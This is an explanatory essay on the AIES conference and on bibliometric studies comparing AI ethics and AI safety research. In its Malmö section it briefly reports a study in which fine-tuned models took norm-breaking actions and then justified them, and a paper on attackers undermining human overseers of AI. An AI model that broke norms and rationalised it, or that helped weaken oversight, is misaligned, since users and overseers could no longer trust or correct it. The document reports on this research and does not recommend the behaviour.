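Ana and Carla would rather a chatbot give a plain answer than a warning. Ana and Ben prefer a warning to a refusal. Ben and Carla prefer a refusal to a plain answer. Whatever the chatbot does, two of the three would prefer something else. Better data about their preferences wouldn't help, since those are already known. Somebody has to choose a rule for combining them, and that choice is partly political. Other Madrid papers studied the same issue in practice, for instance by examining whether a model's output filters match what expert users expect of the model.

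The two keynote speakers were Miriam Fernandez of the Open University, on technology and violence against women, and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria who led the group that drafted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Although the conference had record attendance from authors, Ruttkamp-Bloem's abstract argues that AI ethics is in danger of disappearing from debates about responsible AI. In her account, the field produced abstract principles until about 2020 that had little effect. It then turned to technical methods for applying them, and people began to talk about safety instead of ethics, and risk instead of harm. She wants the field to return to the question of why ethics matters, and to ask what a society needs to thrive with AI.

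Her worry is compatible with the chairs' optimism, because a field can produce three times as many papers and still lose influence over companies and governments. Her history also has a weak point, since much of the work called safety does concern harm to actual users. Laura Fearnley and Ibrahim Habli raised a related question in a poster on "concept creep" in safe AI, a term psychologists use for the gradual widening of an idea.

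The first of the two panels was about what might compete with the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies and governments outside the European Union to adopt its rules. The second was about how to teach AI ethics to people trained in computer science.

### Malmö, 2026

Regulation was even more prominent in Malmö, where the panel was called "Who Sets the Terms? AI Governance as Geopolitics". *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?* (Smith, 2026) lists four keynotes, including Stefan Larsson on AI in the Nordic public sector, Irina Shklovski on the limits of "responsible AI", and Tadayoshi Kohno on what AI ethics can learn from 25 years of computer security research.

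The fourth speaker, Sandra Wachter of Oxford, criticized deregulation. In the abstract printed in AAAI's *Keynote Speakers* (2026), she argues that large technology companies have successfully lobbied to stop and revise the EU's AI Act and to shelve a planned directive on liability for AI. She objects that nobody measures the downsides, such as how many people will have no legal remedy when an AI system harms them. She proposes treating the public as a de facto shareholder in AI companies, with a right to socially beneficial technology in return for its investment. Her proposal depends largely on what counts as an investment. Public research grants are a fairly easy case, but including the ordinary writing that companies use to train their models would be more contentious.

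AAAI's call for papers had listed "Control, alignment, and scalable oversight of AI systems" as a topic. Scalable oversight, a central problem in AI safety, means supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check directly. None of the six paper sessions was about it. Their themes were bias, work and education, law and accountability, health, auditing, and human vulnerability. One of the four discussion sessions, "Trust, dependence, and human oversight", came closer.

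The session themes cover only part of what AIES accepted, though. If each session had four papers, as in Madrid, only about 40 of the 205 or more papers were presented as talks. The *Proceedings* also include papers by Benjamin Lange on whether alignment resembles a fiduciary's duty (the duty of a lawyer or trustee to put the client's interests first) and by Toni Lorente on how to manage systemic risks from general-purpose AI. Jonas Ditz and colleagues examined how an attacker might undermine the people who oversee an AI system. Majid Ghasemi and colleagues concluded that having AI agents enforce rules on each other is not enough to keep a group of them aligned.

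Two papers dealt with problems for governments. Lily Stelling, Jacob Charnock, Kevin Wei and David Krueger interviewed experts about governance that relies on evaluations, in which test results determine what a developer may or must do with a model. Such rules can only be as good as the tests. Chris Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan studied AI agents flooding government services. An agent can file an appeal or a complaint with almost no effort from the person it works for, but an official may still have to read it and reply.

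Long Hoang Nguyen and colleagues studied the datasets of moral judgments that developers use to align models. According to the abstract in *The ii group has two papers accepted at the 9th AAAI/ACM Conference* (2026), from the Technical University of Munich, they fine-tuned models on such data (trained them further on chosen examples) and then gave them dilemmas with a strong conflict. Models fine-tuned on norm-breaking examples took actions that departed from the norms and then justified them. This suggests that a model can treat a moral dataset as a guide to action, even if its developers considered the data neutral information. A safety test done before fine-tuning may therefore reveal little about how the model behaves afterwards.

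Many of the other papers continued the conference's usual work on present systems. A Pranav and Anne Lauscher found no empirical benefit from training on mass surveillance datasets, which removes one argument for using them. Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Kohno showed that misleading AI-generated summaries distort people's memories. Auditing, which had produced one of the most influential AIES papers in 2019, had become familiar enough to provoke a backlash from Alicia DeVrio and David Gray Widder in "No More Plaudits for Algorithm Audits".

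Some researchers who had written earlier papers on long-term questions also returned. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had worked on the off switch, co-wrote a paper on personalizing AI to fit "the better you". Ben Bucknall, who had described present AI as an existential risk factor, co-wrote one on companies that update their models without telling users.

AAAI does not seem to have announced a place or date for a 2027 conference. In May 2026, its page *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2024) listed no meeting after Malmö.

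## Between the AI ethics and AI safety communities

Francesca Rossi said she founded AIES so that researchers from different disciplines could present their work to each other. A conference can do that without connecting AI ethics and AI safety, because a philosopher and a computer scientist may both belong to the same community. Since 2022, several groups of researchers have counted what AIES and similar conferences publish, and their results help show how far AIES connects the two communities.

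### Abstract and concrete papers

The earliest of these counts came from within AI ethics. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) annotated 526 papers that AIES and FAccT published from 2018 to 2021. Two people independently annotated 91% of the papers, reading the abstract, introduction and conclusion of each. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was above 0.9 on every measure, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

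They used three measures. "Concreteness" separates papers about existing applications, particular people or social settings from papers that rely on thought experiments, universal principles or mainly mathematical definitions. "Disparity" records how seriously a paper addresses unequal effects on different groups, from "strong" (its main subject) through "medium" and "weak" (a passing mention) to "agnostic" (no mention). Another label, "inadequate", covers papers that treat the subject naively or might make inequality worse. "Explicitness" records whether a paper that discusses such effects names the affected groups.

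| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIES, concrete | 38% | 51% | 32% | 64% | 48% |
| FAccT, concrete | 56% | 49% | 68% | 54% | 58% |
| AIES, agnostic | 70% | 61% | 39% | 34% | 50% |
| FAccT, agnostic | 12% | 32% | 28% | 22% | 25% |

By 2021 AIES was more concrete than FAccT and its share of agnostic papers had halved, although it looks like the more abstract conference over the four years combined. The 2018 figures are the least reliable, because FAccT had only about 16 papers that year and the AIES percentages imply about 81, some 20 more than the conference accepted. The annotators probably included short student abstracts. Still, agnostic and weak papers together made up most of the output of both conferences, and 62% of the weak ones named no affected group.

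Birhane and colleagues blame this partly on Western moral philosophy, which looks for principles that hold at any time and place. That search can drift toward hypothetical questions, such as threats from superintelligence, while people lose jobs or opportunities because of existing systems. They add that people with little to lose are the most comfortable with abstraction and can treat fairness as a number in a table. They accept that abstraction is vital in fields like mathematics, and that the line between abstract and concrete is blurred.

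Birhane and colleagues' main example is COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. After the news organization ProPublica criticized it in 2016, many AIES and FAccT papers used the COMPAS data to test ways of making such predictions fairer. Birhane and colleagues object that most of these papers don't ask why Black communities are more likely to be treated as criminal, or whether better predictions help defendants.

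Abstract reasoning can be useful even here. Suppose a program flags people it expects the police to rearrest. There are 100 people in each of two groups, and the police will rearrest 50 from the first and 20 from the second. In each group, the program flags 80% of the people who will be rearrested, and 80% of the people it flags are rearrested. It therefore flags 50 people in the first group, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. The program looks even-handed by these two 80% rates, but among people who will not be rearrested, it wrongly flags 10 out of 50 (20%) in the first group and only 4 out of 80 (5%) in the second.

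As long as the groups' rearrest rates differ, no adjustment can make all three percentages equal unless the program flags nobody wrongly. This holds for any program in any city, so a court that demands all three is asking for something impossible. The calculation also has the problem that Birhane and colleagues describe, because it takes the 50 and the 20 as given although they depend partly on whom the police choose to stop.

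Papers about future AI systems have no actual victims to study, so they have to rely on models and thought experiments. Carey's paper on the off switch would almost certainly count as abstract and agnostic, even though it is about a machine harming the person it is meant to serve. If such machines are likely enough and the harm would be bad enough, waiting for concrete cases is a mistake. A low score on these measures may therefore reflect a paper's subject rather than indifference to the people AI harms.

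### How FAccT differs

FAccT is the closest comparison to AIES, and its own members have studied it in more detail. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) found that 69% of its papers from 2018 to 2021 dealt with fairness, 26% with transparency and 26% with accountability, with some papers counted more than once. It also classed 17% under "long-term impact", but this label has little to do with long-term risk, since the most common subject under it was trust and disinformation.

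Laufer and colleagues also surveyed people who had written, reviewed or organized for FAccT. Safety was among the values respondents wanted the conference to add, and one complained of too little contact with philosophers. Only 60 of the 918 people emailed replied, so it is hard to tell how common these views were. AIES has been more open to both safety and philosophy, with a program chair for philosophy and papers on the control of advanced AI from its first year.

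AIES and FAccT officially cover the effects of AI on society in general, including how it distributes power and welfare. In *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption*, Straub, Morgan and colleagues (2023) argued that in practice both conferences focus on a few topics at the expense of the rest, above all mathematical definitions of fair outcomes. They based this on the two studies above, but only the FAccT study had counted topics, so their case against AIES is weaker.

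### Present harms and future risks

The complaint about superintelligence is part of a wider dispute. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes both sides. Ethics researchers say that concern about unlikely catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already hurts. Safety-minded engineers reply that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to build into a system.

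Some people on the safety side also rank the risks openly. Max Tegmark, who had argued with Walsh in Phoenix, said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct the other issues cease to matter. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called the chance of digital intelligence replacing humans a more serious threat than bias. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro quote both and object that the ranking depends on who defines a catastrophe. Racism against Black people justified slavery and colonialism and still kills people, so they consider it a catastrophe already. They also repeat a claim by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the safety movement has intellectual roots in eugenics. Even if that history is right, it isn't evidence of how likely a future catastrophe is.

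Much of the disagreement is about that likelihood, and about whether the two causes compete for the same resources. Silva and Oduro provide some evidence on the second question. They used a language model to classify 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences, including AIES, accepted from 2020 to 2025. Safety grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4%, and passed ethics in 2025. But ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, and the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. Safety research therefore did not grow by shrinking ethics research, at least in published papers. It may have drawn funding or political attention away from ethics, and Silva and Oduro think attention has shifted most in politics.

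They also found that most safety papers at these conferences are not about catastrophe. Papers on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of them. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3%, deal with scheming by AI systems, methods for controlling such systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

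### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller tested whether members of the two communities write papers together. They collected papers from twelve conferences, including AIES and FAccT, kept the 6,442 that concerned safety or ethics, and classified each by its keywords. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. A chain of at most five collaborations connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels at random.

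The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the communities, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection is fragile. The figure was still 53% when the labels were shuffled, so most of the fragility comes from a few people having very many coauthors. The division between the two communities is real, but just over half of the authors (2,328 of 4,564) had used keywords from both fields.

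### Four ways to treat the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined papers for evidence that ethics and safety researchers read and answer each other, which coauthorship doesn't show. Their ethics set has 1,775 papers, 833 from AIES and 942 from FAccT. Because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they assembled 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

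A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The "engagement" score measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions. A paper that never addresses them gets 1, one that cites the other field in passing gets 2, and one where the relationship is the central topic gets 4. The "integration" score measures how far the paper combines the concerns of both fields. A paper that stays inside its own field, or treats the other only as an opponent, gets 1, and one that builds a joint method or policy proposal gets 4. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four modes:

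| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |

One example of coexistence is a project that let the public help decide how a language model should behave. It combined an idea from ethics with a method from safety, but did not discuss what people in either field think of the other. A typical confrontational paper argues that people who worry about losing control of AI assume that it works, when many deployed systems don't. Examples of bridging include two AIES papers. One, by Prunkl and Whittlestone, is about the near-term and long-term labels. In the other, from 2024, Kush Varshney argues that communities should supply the values for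 the language models they use.

Overall, 95.4% of the papers fall into the disengagement category. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field. This is not necessarily a failing, because a paper on a new fairness metric, for example, may have no reason to mention loss of control.

The differences between the fields are based on few papers. On the ethics side, 26 papers are confrontational and 21 are bridging, compared with 6 and 38 on the safety side. Safety papers are bridging more often mainly because they mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety. Among papers that mention the other field at all, the bridging share is nearly the same (4.8% in ethics and 5.4% in safety), but the confrontational share is still much higher in ethics (5.5%) than in safety (0.9%).

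The two fields engage with each other most on value alignment. About 31% of bridging papers deal with moral reasoning and 25% with teaching a system what to aim for, compared with about 10% each among disengaged papers. Among confrontational papers, the shares are 31% and 38%. Bridging papers typically use a safety method to answer an ethical question, such as whose values a model should follow, while confrontational papers express doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. No bridging or confrontational paper is about making models robust to attacks or unusual inputs, while a fifth of disengaged papers are.

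Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest several problems that the fields could share, including how safeguards interfere with each other. For example, Silva and Oduro list six papers showing that filters for toxic language, or similar safety measures, harm racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. All six present this as an ethics problem, although the measures exist to make models safer.

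The fields may also be converging. The wording of their titles and abstracts has become more similar over the years, with safety papers coming to read more like ethics papers. But AI writing tools make all scientific prose more alike, which could explain some of the change.

The scores warrant some caution. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, and their agreement with the model was at first modest, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own score if the reasons convinced them. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, but it also meant their scores were no longer independent of the model's. They also checked only 100 of the nearly 3,400 papers the model classed as disengaged. If the model misclassified 2% of the 3,400, the other three modes would contain about 230 papers instead of 163.

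The main weakness for judging AIES is how they sorted the papers. They counted everything from AIES as ethics, including papers like Carey's, while *Corrigibility*, from the 2015 AAAI workshop, is in their safety set. A conference that published equal amounts of both kinds of work would therefore look the same as one that published only ethics. They also report all their results for AIES and FAccT together, though they have put the annotated papers online, so someone could probably calculate the figures for AIES alone.

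Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's set of 833 AIES papers must include some from 2025, because the conference had accepted only 605 through 2024. They say they retrieved the papers by July 2025, but their examples include some from the Madrid conference that October, so they must have added that year's papers later. AIES had accepted 843 papers through 2025, and the missing ten are probably papers it accepted but never printed. It printed 446 from 2018 to 2023, nine fewer than it had accepted, and adding the 388 accepted in the next two years gives 834.

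### Where safety researchers publish

Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found, 97.1% appeared at the large conferences on machine learning and language processing, such as NeurIPS and ICML. The other 63 appeared at AIES, FAccT and EAAMO, a smaller conference on fair access to algorithms and markets. The large conferences published 97.5% of all the papers in the study, so the low count at the ethics conferences does not by itself suggest avoidance. Safety papers made up 3.7% of the papers at the three ethics conferences and 3.1% at the large ones. In 2025 the shares were 5.9% and 6.4%.

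Safety papers are about as common at the ethics conferences as elsewhere in AI research, which is still low for a meeting place between the two communities. About 85% of the papers at the three conferences were on ethics. These figures depend on narrow definitions. Silva and Oduro usually counted social bias in language models as ethics, and left general work on reliability out of both fields. Their totals for AIES in 2022 and 2023 are also higher than the number of papers it accepted, but not by enough to affect the comparison.

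Much safety research never reaches a conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints in their collection because safety researchers often release new results as preprints and blog posts, and they name LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as influential online forums for discussion. This practice may partly explain why Silva and Oduro found so few papers on scheming and control. It also puts AIES at a disadvantage, because researchers whose colleagues will read and answer a post the same week have little reason to wait for a yearly deadline and months of review.

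The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a newer professional body with its own conference, has both fields in its name. Roytburg and Miller welcome it as a first act of unification, but note that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count the association among the bridging efforts already underway. In their general account of compartmentalized coexistence, however, they list parallel tracks that never meet as one way people can share a venue and still talk past one another. Roytburg and Miller want joint tracks, events for doctoral students that require technical and social scientists to write together, and review panels drawn from both fields. Mixed panels may be the hardest of these to get right. In the FAccT survey, members rated the conference 3.95 out of 5 for exposing them to other disciplines, but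 only 3.11 for the effect of mixed backgrounds on the quality of its reviews.
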